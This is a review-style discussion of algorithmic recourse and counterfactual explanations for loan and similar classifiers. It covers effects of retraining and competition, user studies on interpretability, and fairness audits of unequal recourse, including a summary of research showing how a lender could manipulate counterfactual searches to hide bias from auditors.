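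König and colleagues tested this in five artificial settings and one based on college grades. Each setting had one feature of each kind. The researchers made the sign of qualification easier to change, so ordinary counterfactuals always targeted it. In the college setting, the acceptance rate of people who followed this advice fell by nearly 80% after retraining. When the advice was limited to changes that improved people's qualifications, acceptance rates stayed the same in all six settings.

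A person who really improves may still be rejected, though. In one of their theoretical examples, 55% of people with a degree are qualified, and the employer accepts any group in which at least half the people are qualified. Getting a degree would make 18% of the rejected applicants qualified. If they all get one and make up a fifth of the new training data, the qualified share of degree holders falls to 43%. The retrained classifier then rejects everyone with a degree, including people who already had one.

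One response to the risk that a lender will update its model is to look for a profile that most plausible future classifiers would accept. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) criticizes this because it places the whole burden on the applicant, who has to make a bigger change. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues proposed instead that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, and that the lender should approve anyone who makes the changes it describes. That seems fairer, but a lender with a fixed number of loans can't make the same promise to everyone.

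### When many people follow the advice

Suppose ten people with scores from 1 to 10 apply for four loans, so the lowest successful score is 7. The bank tells the people with 4, 5 and 6 to reach 7, and they all do. When everyone applies again, three loans go to the people with 8, 9 and 10, which leaves one loan for the four people with 7, each of whom has a 25% chance of getting it. All three explanations were correct when the bank gave them, but at least two of the people who followed them will be rejected again.

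Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, studied this on four real and two artificial datasets. In most experiments, the lender accepted the top 40% of people. Rejected applicants could change their features up to a limit, and the lender then set a new cutoff. When everyone who could reach the old cutoff did so, they made considerable changes but were hardly more likely to be accepted than if they had done nothing.

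Jabbari then compared two ways of planning for the competition. One set the same, higher target score for everyone, and the other learned a separate target for each person. Individual targets could get the most people accepted, but a common target often required less change for the same result. In one test on Californian income data, individual targets got 51% of the rejected applicants accepted at a mean cost of 1.11, while a common target got about as many accepted at 0.61.

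In principle, the best plan with individual targets can't be worse than the best plan with a common one, because a planner could give everyone the same target. The extra cost comes from how the algorithm sets and learns the targets.

Rejected people who gain places also displace others. If 51% of the rejected 60% get in, they take about 31 of every 40 places, so more than three-quarters of the people originally accepted lose theirs. In Jabbari's model, those people compete again but don't try to improve. If they did, the advice would probably work less well.

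Advising fewer people is sometimes better. In one artificial dataset, Jabbari's algorithm chose who should act and got 13.9% of the rejected applicants accepted. When everyone who could reach their target acted, the share accepted rose only to 14.4%, while the mean cost increased by half. A bank that used the algorithm would have to leave some applicants without advice, even though they could have reached the old cutoff.

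Other models of competition are also discouraging. In the simulations in *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023), people compete with one another and with new applicants, and recourse is reliable over time only under a few combinations of settings. *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments* (2026) models the process as a game and finds that limited places can lead to lasting divisions with little upward mobility. In *Collective Counterfactual Explanations via Optimal Transport*, Ehyaei, Shirali and Samadi (2024) propose planning everyone's changes together, accounting for how many people already have similar profiles.

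This work supports coordinating advice when places are limited, but the advice doesn't have to be the same for everyone. Even with Jabbari's common target, people reach the score by whichever route is easiest for them. Sending a whole group to the same profile could make the problem worse, because everyone who reaches it has the same score. Coordination matters much less if a bank can approve everyone who meets its standard.

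### Single actions, directions and menus

A single shared action has all these problems, and it also doesn't work for anyone who can't change one of the features it involves. Even people who can change them may have to do far more than necessary, as with the four rejected applicants. A shared direction avoids some of that unnecessary effort if the bank tells each person how far to go.

A short list of actions is more useful than a single action. Suppose each applicant can change only two of four features. If a bank picks one feature without asking, half the applicants can't act on the advice. If it offers four actions, one for each feature, every applicant can try two of them, although each action still has to be large enough to work for that applicant.

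Local explanations can list several options too, which Wachter and colleagues thought would often be more informative than giving only the closest counterfactual. Ustun and colleagues produce such lists automatically. For one person denied credit, the options included paying $790, paying $515 and having one more month with a zero balance, or paying nothing and having three more months with a zero balance. Each amount fits that person, which a shared list of fixed actions can't ensure.

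No shared explanation can help someone who has no recourse. If an exact search proves that none of her allowed changes would work, every action on a shared menu will either fail for her or require a change she can't make.

But the bank and future applicants can also act on an explanation. If thousands of people are rejected because they once defaulted, a global summary can show the bank that its choice of feature excludes them, and the bank can change that choice. People can also read a published menu before they apply, while they still have time to prepare. The "low" rating for global explanations makes sense for a rejected applicant who wants precise instructions, but it doesn't account for either use.

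### Evidence from real applicants

None of these experiments followed real applicants who received an explanation, acted on it and applied again. Budde and colleagues generated people's preferences at random, and Jabbari mostly assumed that everyone would follow the advice. When Jabbari relaxed this assumption on the German credit data, 21% of the initially rejected applicants were accepted if half of those advised followed it, compared with 31% if all did.

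De Toni and colleagues write that suitable data are unavailable or hard to obtain, although banks hold records of people who reapply. A bank could add the explanation each person received to those records, then check how many people made the suggested changes, how long that took and whether they were approved. It could also give some applicants a personal explanation and others a shared menu to test the ratings in the table directly.

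## Interpretability: what people understand from each kind

Whether an explanation is interpretable depends on what the reader needs it for. An applicant who reads "income +£5,000" knows what to aim for. But a developer can't use it to predict how the classifier will treat other cases, and an auditor learns almost nothing from it about how the bank treats women.

Some user studies ask participants questions with right and wrong answers, while others ask which explanation they prefer or whether they find an explanation clear. People can like an explanation and still misread it, so the two kinds of result should be treated separately.

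### Working out what to do

In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) asked 252 American adults to imagine that a lender had rejected their loan application. Some participants saw a counterfactual with exact values, such as an income of $854. Others saw ranges, such as an income between $412 and $1,013, and the classifier was guaranteed to approve any application within all the ranges.

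Each participant answered 12 questions of three types. They chose the change most likely to lead to approval, predicted the decision on an altered application, and picked the feature that could most easily turn an approved application back into a rejected one. People who saw ranges answered 9.2 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.5 for people who saw exact values.

Some of this gap comes from the test itself, because the last two types of question depend on where approval ends, which a single point doesn't show. But the gap was just as large for the first type. Of the 125 people who saw exact values, 45 said they assumed that an application close to the suggested one would probably succeed, which isn't always true. An applicant who assumes this could make almost all of the suggested change and still be rejected.

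All the explanations in this experiment were local, but shared explanations can also use ranges. The T-CREx rule "savings at least 6" is one example, whereas many local methods return exact values. A shared explanation could therefore be easier to use than a personal one simply because it gives a range.

Participants who felt they understood the system tended to score higher, but self-rated understanding and confidence together accounted for only 24% of the variation in scores. Asking people whether they understand is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

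Offering several options also seems to help. According to VanNostrand and colleagues, people in the loan scenario of *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users* (2023) understood more when they saw several counterfactuals than when they saw one, even though the paper raises the concern that seeing several at once could confuse people without technical knowledge. This is encouraging for short menus of actions, but the study didn't test menus that many applicants share.

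### Predicting decisions on many cases

The idea behind Group-CF came from dairy farmers. In focus groups about software that predicts mastitis, an inflammation of the udder, farmers said they would learn more about illness in the herd if similar cows came with the same counterfactual. Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, then tested shared counterfactuals on 207 members of the public. (The same team published a conference version in 2024 as *Explaining Multiple Instances Counterfactually*. The figures here come from the 2023 preprint.)

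Participants guessed whether a classifier would predict that people in the Adult census data earned more or less than $50,000 a year. In a training phase, they guessed 40 cases and saw the classifier's answer and a counterfactual after each one. They then guessed 40 new cases without help.

One set of participants saw individual counterfactuals in training. For example, Tom would have needed to work 50 hours a week, Mary 62 and Joe 45. A second set saw shared targets, such as 50 hours for all three. A third set saw the shared targets and a hint that the person belonged to a group with similar characteristics. The individual and shared counterfactuals always changed two features and required changes of similar size.

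| Average result | Individual | Shared | Shared, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses on new cases | 81.6% | 83.9% | 83.2% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.96 | 3.94 | 4.05 |
| Satisfaction (questionnaire total) | 26.6 | 25.8 | 28.5 |
| Trust (questionnaire total) | 24.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 |

The largest difference in accuracy was about one more correct guess in 40. No difference between the three conditions was statistically significant on any of these measures. The study had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect, so if shared counterfactuals helped in this task, they probably didn't help much.

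Warren and colleagues nevertheless conclude that group counterfactuals bring "modest but definite improvements". They rely on a test for a rising trend from individual counterfactuals to shared ones to shared ones with a hint. The test was significant for all four measures, but only average trust rose steadily. The test also seems to count each of the 40 cases, or each of the eight questions on a questionnaire, as a separate piece of evidence, so it is weak evidence that new participants would show the same trend.

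The task may have been too easy to reveal a difference, because participants across all three conditions already guessed 79.5% of the cases correctly during training. Their accuracy rose to 82.9% on the new cases, but everyone had seen correct answers as well as explanations, so practice alone could account for the rise.

The order of the cases may matter as well. The training cases came from eight sets of five similar people, shuffled together. Participants tended to do better on sets whose members appeared close together, so Warren and colleagues recommend showing each group's members consecutively. That seems sensible, but seeing similar cases in a row may help people spot a pattern whichever explanation they get. The correlation between spacing and performance was slightly stronger with individual counterfactuals (−0.43) than with shared ones without a hint (−0.38).

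### Finding a bias

Auditors have more to gain from shared explanations. Rawal and Lakkaraju built a classifier that required people of one race to change twice as many features as everyone else, then asked 21 participants whether it was biased. Some saw AReS rules for each racial group, and others saw averages of individual recourses.

Nine of the ten people who saw AReS explanations noticed the bias, and seven described it correctly. Of the ten who saw averages, two noticed it and none could describe it. Warren and colleagues question whether such a small study can support firm conclusions. For this classifier it probably can, because chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

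A better objection is that the test favoured AReS. The biased classifier was itself a set of rules in the format AReS uses, so AReS only had to recover them. Rawal and Lakkaraju also ran the test with 36 more people and two ordinary classifiers, and the advantage shrank:

| Classifier | Noticed the bias: AReS | Noticed the bias: averages | Described it: AReS | Described it: averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
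| Biased rule set | 90% | 20% | 70% | 0% |
| Neural network | 89% | 44% | 56% | 11% |
| Logistic regression | 89% | 89% | 67% | 44% |

The percentages for the last two classifiers are consistent with groups of nine people, which are too small to rule out chance. The comparison also did not include an auditor who reads the individual explanations. Averaging can hide a pattern that such an auditor might see by comparing ten women's explanations with ten men's.

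### Why the number of people per rule matters

Ley and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the rules alone pointed to the wrong conclusion. They recruited 24 people with a background in AI and gave half of them AReS explanations and the other half GLOBE-CE explanations. They excluded seven people who failed a question that checked whether they understood the concepts, and one more to make the groups equal, which left eight people per method.

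The first classifier was a decision tree that set stricter requirements for women than for men. Rejected applicants of either sex might need healthcare, a change with a cost of 1. The other possible change had a cost of 3 for women and 2 for men, who needed a job and property. A reader who sees only these rules would conclude that women have a harder time getting approved.

But 90% of the rejected women already met the more expensive requirement and needed only healthcare, while 90% of the rejected men had healthcare and needed the job and property. If the remaining 10% of each sex needed the other change, the mean costs are:

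- Women: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2
- Men: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9

The classifier was therefore biased against women in what it required, but recourse required larger changes from the rejected men. Seven of the eight AReS readers said that recourse was biased, but none described the bias correctly. Seven of the eight GLOBE-CE readers described it correctly, because their explanations showed how many people each rule applied to.

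Both methods in this test produce global explanations, so the result isn't evidence for one level over another. AReS might have done as well if its rules had come with the same counts. In Rawal and Lakkaraju's first test, people reading the AReS rules didn't need counts because the rules showed that people of one race had to change twice as many features.

The second classifier had a recourse bias against foreign workers. Four of the eight GLOBE-CE readers described it correctly, but none of the eight AReS readers did. Ley and colleagues attribute the difference to AReS's failure to find the lowest-cost changes, which hid the real gap between the groups. The result is suggestive, but with so few readers it could be due to chance. Half the GLOBE-CE readers also missed or misdescribed the bias, although all of them knew something about machine learning.

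### What people prefer

Kavouras and colleagues asked 55 people, mainly PhD students and machine-learning researchers, to rank three kinds of output. They combined the rankings with a Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each person ranks it.

| Output | Borda score |
|---|---|
| GLANCE, three actions | 473 |
| GLOBE-CE, 58 to 526 actions | 277 |
| GLOBE-CE, three actions | 241 |

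Participants preferred GLANCE's three actions to the much longer lists, even though those covered more people at a lower cost. Kavouras and colleagues take this as evidence that small sets are easier to interpret. But GLOBE-CE's three actions came last, so participants didn't want a short list if it worked badly. Participants only ranked the lists and didn't have to use them to choose an action or predict a decision.

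In a second part, participants compared pairs of methods. When a rival was better than GLANCE on both coverage and cost, 74.5% of participants still chose GLANCE, citing its steadier results. A developer who has to rerun a method on new data has good reason to care about steadiness, but an applicant receives the result of a single run and might well choose differently.

Preferences also vary between people with the same task. In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021), 54 participants chose between a plain counterfactual, general advice on how to achieve it, and specific instructions. They picked specific instructions in about 7 of 15 scenarios on average, but one person picked them once and others 13 times.

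In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) showed 20 online workers pairs of ways to get a rejected loan approved. The researchers chose pairs in which the smaller total change was the one they estimated to be harder, so the results might differ for ordinary pairs. The workers preferred the smaller change 64% of the time, which means the researchers' estimate of difficulty matched their choices only 36% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. The workers also disagreed about which features are hard to change, with one ranking credit score as the hardest and another ranking it as easier than income.

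After a second study with 41 people, Choudhury and colleagues proposed that people first rule out any option that changes a feature by more than they can accept, then choose the remaining option they find easiest. This model predicted 84% of choices. It suggests that if everyone is given the same action, many people will find it unacceptable, whereas a menu gives them a choice.

The usual computed measures of explanation quality also predict people's ratings poorly. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, had 167 people rate 85 local counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They compared the ratings with seven measures, including distance, the number of features changed and closeness to real data. The correlations were generally weak and varied between datasets, and combining the measures didn't reliably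 help. However, with at most 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

Participants rated how accurate, understandable, plausible, detailed and satisfying each explanation was. These ratings were so closely correlated that one underlying score accounted for 74% of their variation. A high rating for "understandable" may therefore mostly reflect how much the person liked the explanation. The first study in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) has a similar limit, because it asked people which explanation seemed more actionable but didn't test which one they could act on.

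### Turning counterfactuals into prose

Some researchers now use language models to make counterfactuals easier to read. For recommender systems, a counterfactual lists the changes to a user's history that would have led to a different recommendation, and the list can be long. *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026) uses a language model to condense these lists into short explanations. Its experiments on film ratings suggest that the explanations are easier to understand and stay true to the original counterfactuals.

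*Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes a method that generates several accounts of the same counterfactual and then combines them. The instructions for combining them include a warning that the accounts may "partially contradict each other", even though they all describe the same change.

Putting counterfactuals into prose may not help people much on its own. VanNostrand and colleagues presented the same counterfactuals as tables, sentences or number lines, and found no clear effect on understanding. People who read sentences took about eight minutes to answer the questions, compared with six for people who saw number lines. However, those sentences came from a fixed template, whereas a language model can also select what to leave out.

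Summarizing could shorten a long explanation, but it could also make it wrong. If an applicant needs to use less of her credit and open two more accounts, she would be rejected again after following a summary that mentions only the credit. A bank could guard against this by extracting the changes from the summary, applying them to her profile and running the classifier again. For a shared explanation, it would have to repeat the check for everyone who receives it.

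### "Complex", "abstract" and "balanced"

The table of ratings lists local explanations as "complex". That rating makes sense for an auditor who has thousands of them to read. Averaging them is not an easy solution, because people who saw averages did badly with two of the three biased classifiers. The rating doesn't make sense for an applicant who has only one explanation to read, and VanNostrand and colleagues' participants did well with local explanations that gave ranges.

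A shared direction with no end point can fairly be called abstract, but a global explanation can be concrete enough for an audit. Most of the GLOBE-CE readers could correctly describe a misleading bias once they knew how many people each rule covered.

None of these studies compared all three levels on the same task, and none recruited rejected applicants, working loan officers or regulators, though some participants played those roles. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), for instance, people approved or rejected loan requests with different kinds of AI help. One kind was a set of three counterfactuals for each applicant, but none was an explanation shared across applicants.

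The label "balanced" has the least evidence. Warren and colleagues made the only direct comparison between group and individual counterfactuals and found little difference. Group-wise explanations may still help someone who knows the field and handles many similar cases, as the dairy farmers expected. The comparison did not test this, because its participants were members of the public guessing strangers' incomes.

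## Fairness analysis: what each kind shows or hides about unequal treatment

A bank can reject women and men at the same rate and still require much larger changes from rejected applicants of one sex before approving them. Unequal recourse can therefore occur without unequal decisions, and the reverse is also possible.

*On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* by von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020) gives a simple example in which two groups have the same average income, but incomes vary more in one of them. A credit-card company approves everyone above the average, which in the example is the right decision for every applicant. It approves half of each group and makes no mistakes, so it satisfies several standard tests of fair decisions. But if incomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 2 in the other, the average rejected person is 0.8 short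 of the cutoff in the first group and 1.6 short in the second.

Conversely, a company could reject 80% of one group and 20% of another while the people it rejects have the same average shortfall in both groups.

Removing sex from a classifier's inputs doesn't prevent unequal recourse. Ustun and colleagues trained a classifier on the German credit data without gender, then compared men and women who had the same outcome and a similar predicted risk. The difficulty of recourse still differed between the sexes. This can happen because people with the same score may differ in which features they can still improve.

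### Burden

Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, gave the first formal definition of equal recourse. Later papers call the average in it a group's burden:

burden of G = mean, over the rejected members of G, of the lowest cost that gets each one approved

recourse gap = | burden of G₁ − burden of G₂ |

Because burden leaves out the people a lender approves, it can fall when the lender treats a group worse. Suppose a lender has rejected two women who are 4 and 5 points short. It then raises the cutoff for women by one point and rejects ten more, each half a point short. The first two women are now 5 and 6 points short, but the women's burden falls from 4.5 to 1.3. An auditor should therefore read burden alongside rejection rates.

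### The four applicants, compared by sex

Suppose two of the four rejected applicants from earlier, A and C, are women, and the other two, B and D, are men. The table shows the mean cost for each sex under different explanations.

| What the lender issues | Women (A, C) | Men (B, D) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate action for each person | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| "Raise income", amount set per person | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
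| "Income +2" or "savings +3" | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| "Income +5" | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| One fixed action for each sex | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The classifier and the applicants are the same in every row. With the two shared actions, the gap disappears because those actions make A and C change more than necessary. The gap reappears when the lender looks for one action per sex, since "income +1 and savings +1" works for both women, while the men need a change of 5 points.

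Coverage can hide a gap in the same way. Two actions tied earlier at 50% coverage, but "income +2" helps one woman and one man, while "income +1 and savings +1" helps both women and neither man.

These results don't fit well with the published table, which rates group-wise explanations as "strong" for fairness analysis and local ones as "limited". The two shared actions are a group-wise explanation, but each of their explanation groups contains one woman and one man, so comparing those groups reveals nothing about sex. An auditor has to compare protected groups to see the gap. A single local explanation can't show it, but averaging the costs of many local explanations by sex works well, and computing a few thousand of them takes minutes.

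Local counterfactuals can also help identify the cause of a gap, which average costs don't show. PreCoF, an earlier method that *FACEGroup* describes, finds explicit bias when changing only a sensitive attribute would reverse the decision. To find implicit bias, it removes the sensitive attributes from the training data and checks whether the counterfactuals for different groups still depend on different features.

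### How a poor explanation can invent a gap

Ley and colleagues argue that global explanations support accurate conclusions about bias only if they have the highest possible coverage and the lowest possible cost. Otherwise, the explanations can hide a real gap between groups or suggest one that doesn't exist.

The table above shows how excess cost hides a gap. Excess cost can also show a gap where none exists. A and C are each one point short of approval, so neither is worse off. But if the lender describes recourse only as "raise income", A needs 1 point and C needs 5, so C appears to be five times as far from approval.

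Low coverage causes similar errors because the average leaves out anyone the explanation doesn't help. If an explanation works only for the easy cases in one group and for everyone in the other, the first group will look better off than it is.

To compare two protected groups, Ley and colleagues suggest finding a direction for each one separately. They recommend drawing the same random candidates for both, so that chance doesn't create a difference between them. An auditor can also test each group's result on the other group. In the lending example, the women's action works for neither man, while the men's "income +5" works for both women.

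This argument is sound, but it sets a standard that GLOBE-CE itself doesn't always meet. On HELOC with XGBoost, even three directions left out a fifth of the rejected applicants, who would be missing from any comparison. The argument also applies to local explanations. If DiCE's random search misses the smallest change by more for one group than for another, averaging thousands of its results won't remove the error.

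### Beyond the average

Even when it is computed exactly, a group's burden, the average change its members need, can mislead about which group is worse off. *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (Kavouras, Tsopelas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with ten employees whom a classifier has turned down for promotion, five from each of two racial groups. The burden is 2 for the first group and 2.2 for the second, but the second group's is higher only because one employee needs a change of 6. The other four need at most 2. If changes above 2 are unrealistic, four employees in the second group can get promoted and only three in the first.

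Their method, FACTS, therefore includes several measures of fairness:

| Measure | The classifier is fair if |
|---|---|
| Equal effectiveness, micro view | The same share of each group can get approved through at least one available action |
| Equal effectiveness, macro view | Each group's best single action works for the same share of its members |
| Equal choice of recourse | Both groups have the same number of actions that work for at least a set share of members |
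| Equal effectiveness within budget | The same share of each group can get approved without exceeding a set cost |
| Equal cost of effectiveness | Getting a set share of each group approved has the same minimum cost |

Unequal treatment can be examined in a micro view, where people each take the action that is best for them, or in a macro view, where an organisation applies one action to a whole group and bears the cost. Suppose two groups of employees have the same individual costs, but one mostly needs to work more efficiently and the other needs more valuable projects. A training programme in efficiency could get two-thirds of the first group promoted and nobody in the second. Comparing individual costs wouldn't reveal this difference, which is a good reason to test shared actions when someone plans to use them.

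The first three measures don't require a cost function. This is useful because experts may disagree about costs, and a dishonest expert could choose costs that hide a bias. But the auditor still has to decide which actions to count.

### An audit with FACTS

FACTS works in three steps:

1. It searches the rejected women and the rejected men separately for common combinations of features, such as "married, full-time, clerical", and keeps the combinations that occur in both. It finds possible actions by searching for common combinations among the people the classifier approved.
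2. For each subgroup, it tries the actions that change features in the subgroup's description, and records how many of the women and men each action would get approved.
3. It scores the difference between the sexes on every measure and ranks the subgroups by each score.

Kavouras and colleagues ran FACTS on the Adult census data with a logistic regression that predicts high incomes. These three subgroups each came first on one of the measures:

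| Subgroup | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White, married, full-time clerical workers in the private sector | 8 actions work for at least 70% | 2 actions do |
| Salespeople aged 41 to 50 | Best action works for 40% | Best action works for 7% |
| White people aged 41 to 50 who never married and don't live in a family | No action works for 70% | "Get married" works for 70.5% |

The salespeople are the clearest case. Moving into management would get 40% of the men classified as high earners but only 7% of the women. Yet this subgroup counts as perfectly fair on equal choice with a 70% threshold, because no action works for at least 70% of either sex.

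The result for clerical workers depends heavily on the threshold. Seven of the men's eight actions work for exactly 70% of the men, and both of the women's actions work for 74.5% of the women. Raising the threshold to 71% would leave the men with one action and the women with two, which would reverse the direction of the bias. Under equal effectiveness, the sexes differ by only 0.04 percentage points in this subgroup, which ranks 10,063rd.

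The result also depends on how a subgroup is described. In a broader group of married, full-time clerical workers, working overtime in a management job succeeds for 72% of the men, while no action reaches 70% for the women. FACTS gives this difference an infinite score. But both actions that work for women in the narrower group involve becoming self-employed, and FACTS doesn't test self-employment in the broader group because that group's description doesn't mention the type of employer.

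Kavouras and colleagues recommend running FACTS with many settings and treating the results as leads to investigate. That seems right. With more than ten thousand subgroups, some large differences will arise by chance, so an auditor should check the top results on new data.

### An audit with FACEGroup

*FACEGroup* focuses more on whether people could make the changes. It builds a network of the people in the data. An arrow leads from one person to another if the change between them is small and possible, so age can't fall and race can't change. A rejected person's possible counterfactuals are the approved people they can reach by following arrows.

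Parts of the network with no arrows between them become the subgroups. The method then picks a few approved profiles as shared targets. It can either cover as many people as possible within a cost limit or minimize the highest cost anyone faces at a required level of coverage.

On the Adult data with XGBoost, covering all the women took at least 9 targets, with a highest cost of 0.93. Covering all the men took 12, with a highest cost of 1.04. The paper concludes that men face a systematic disadvantage in reaching full coverage, but its results at lower coverage are different:

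| Targets allowed | Women covered | Men covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 66% |
| 5 | 94% | 97% |
| 9 | 100% | 99% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

With up to five targets, the method covers a larger share of men than of women. Men need more targets overall only because of the last 1% of them. The cost of covering half of each group is also slightly lower for men (0.20 versus 0.22). Men may need more targets for full coverage because theirs is the larger group, which makes it more likely to include a few unusual people. The coverage percentages are consistent with only about 65 women and 440 men.

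The paper also finds that the Black subgroups have the highest costs among both women and men. This could be important, but the subgroups need checking. The paper divides the women into three subgroups, which it identifies as Black, Native American, and Asian or Pacific Islander. White women should form a fourth, because nobody can change race in the network and most people in the Adult data are White.

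Comparing which features change is more informative, because two groups can have the same burden and still get very different advice. The men's counterfactuals relied more on education and occupation and rarely changed relationship status. The women's often changed it, but a bank should not advise applicants to get married.

*FACEGroup* also checked how many of the counterfactuals from competing methods fit into its network. On the Adult data, 16% of those from AReS did, and fewer than 1% of those from GLOBE-CE. *FACEGroup* scored 100%, but this was almost guaranteed because it chooses its targets from the network. Still, the low figures for the other two suggest that an audit may compare the costs of changes that nobody could make.

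### Where a gap comes from

All the audits so far treat features as independent. Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that this misstates the gap when changing one feature affects another.

The earlier lender adds an applicant's salary to five times their bank balance. Suppose a man and a woman are both $25,000 short, and each can act only on salary. If we ignore side effects, both need a raise of $25,000, so there is no gap. But if he can save 30% of any raise and she can save 10% because she supports her parents, he needs a raise of $10,000 and she needs about $16,700.

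Von Kügelgen and colleagues define a causal version of burden that includes such effects. They also propose a stricter test for individuals that uses a causal model to check whether recourse would be harder for the same person if they belonged to another protected group. The stricter test matters because opposite injustices can cancel out in an average. If recourse is unfairly hard for half the women and unfairly easy for the rest, the women's average burden may look normal.

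The individual test requires strong assumptions about causes, which is why Kavouras and colleagues consider it impractical. It is also unclear what it means to change someone's race while keeping them the same person. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes criteria for assessing fairness for individuals or groups without imagining such a change.

A causal model can also help identify remedies outside the classifier, such as subsidies or tax breaks for a disadvantaged group. In the credit-card example, the company's decisions were already perfectly accurate, and the gap came from the distribution of incomes. Moving the cutoff to close the gap would introduce errors, whereas a subsidy could address it without changing the classifier.

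### Closing the gap in the classifier

Gupta and colleagues close the recourse gap by changing the classifier. For support vector machines, they add a penalty on the gap to the training objective. For other classifiers, they retrain with less weight on rejected people who are far from approval, which tends to move the decision boundary toward those people.

On four datasets, the penalty reduced the gap by 51% to 100% in the training data but only by 0% to 55% on new cases. Accuracy fell by no more than about one percentage point. The reweighting method reduced the gap on new cases by 14% to 100% and lowered accuracy by up to about seven points. These estimates are noisy. In one instance, the gap shrank by 20% in the training data and by 100% on new cases, of which there were only about 200.

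Some people object that equalizing recourse lowers the standard for disadvantaged groups. Gupta and colleagues reply that this assumes the original standard was right. Their reply is stronger when the classifier is inaccurate for a group than when it makes no mistakes, as in the credit-card example.

Groups can also differ in how long recourse takes. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) simulates an advantaged and a disadvantaged population and compares the effort and time each needs to gain approval. It tests the penalty from Gupta and colleagues under different assumptions about how much effort each population makes.

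### Closing the gap in the explanations

Gupta and colleagues argue that choosing explanations that require equal effort can't replace changing the classifier, even though it would be simpler, because the easier changes still exist and people are free to make them. If the lender issues only the two shared actions, A can still get approved with one more point of income, so the effort stays equal only if she doesn't find out.

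Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, generate explanations under fairness constraints taken from FACTS. A program learns by trial and error to produce up to five actions, and earns a higher reward when the actions work for many people, work equally well for two protected groups, and require small changes. In the individual version, each person chooses their best action, and a similar share of each group must succeed. One group version requires a single action that works widely in both groups, and the other requires that both groups have an equal choice of actions. A final version combines the individual requirement with equal choice.

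The experiments used classifiers that the team had already trained to make fair decisions. The drawback of enforcing fairness was clearest on SSL, a criminal-justice dataset, where the protected attribute was gender. Each table cell gives figures for both groups. Reconstruction error measures how poorly a profile fits the data, so a lower error means a more plausible profile.

| Method | Approved | Distance | Reconstruction error |
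|---|---|---|---|
| Individual constraint | 92% / 92% | 0.09 / 0.14 | 0.05 / 0.15 |
| Group: one widely effective action | 99% / 97% | 0.19 / 0.19 | 0.19 / 0.22 |
| Group: equal choice | 91% / 89% | 0.12 / 0.15 | 0.06 / 0.10 |
| Combined constraint | 92% / 92% | 0.28 / 0.26 | 0.26 / 0.32 |
| NiCE (no fairness constraint) | 100% / 100% | 0.05 / 0.10 | 0.54 / 2.14 |

The combined constraint reduced the gap in distance to 0.02, from 0.04 under the individual constraint. But it did so by tripling the distance for one group and doubling it for the other, and the new profiles were less plausible. The single shared action closed the gap almost completely, also by making both groups change more, as happened with the four applicants.

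The combined constraint worsened the counterfactuals less on the other two datasets. On Adult, it increased the average distance from about 0.07 to 0.08, and on a dataset about Alzheimer's disease it made almost no difference. Plausibility hardly changed on either. Requiring equal choice alone did more harm on the Alzheimer's data, where it reduced the share of people with a working counterfactual from about 92% to 83%.

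Ezzeddine and colleagues conclude that fairness constraints don't necessarily reduce the quality of explanations. Their evidence is limited because they didn't run their own method without any constraint. They compared it with NiCE, DiCE and a method based on typical examples, which differ from it in many other ways. NiCE and DiCE also found a working counterfactual for everyone in both groups on the Adult and Alzheimer's data, so there was no gap in success rates to close.

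Some of the changes are also impossible to make. On SSL, one of the two features treated as changeable was a person's age at their latest arrest.

### Hiding a gap from an auditor

A dishonest lender could go further and train a classifier that only appears to offer equal recourse. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) shows how.

A lender can hide unequal treatment from an auditor by exploiting searches that start at a person's profile and improve it step by step, as the method of Wachter and colleagues does. Such a search can stop at a distant counterfactual even when a much closer one exists. The lender trains the classifier so that this happens to everyone, and also learns a small adjustment to the starting profile that leads the search to the closer counterfactual. In one example, the adjustment adds half a year to a man's age. An auditor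 who runs the search on the original profiles finds that men and women need changes of similar size. The lender then adjusts the men's profiles before computing their explanations, and gives them advice that is much easier to follow.

Slack and colleagues tested this on the German credit data and on a dataset that classifies American communities by their risk of violent crime. For the communities, the protected group consisted of those with a Black majority. The table shows the average cost of a low-risk classification for each group, with a separate manipulated model for each search method:

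| Search method | Majority-Black communities | Other communities | Other communities, after the nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 |
| The same, favouring fewer changes | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 |
| Prototypes | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 |
| DiCE | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 |

In the first row, the auditor would see almost no gap, although the nudge makes the changes needed for recourse 20 times smaller. The deception worked less well with DiCE, where a gap of 7 remained visible. On the German data, where the search could change only seven features, the nudge roughly halved the size of the changes needed.

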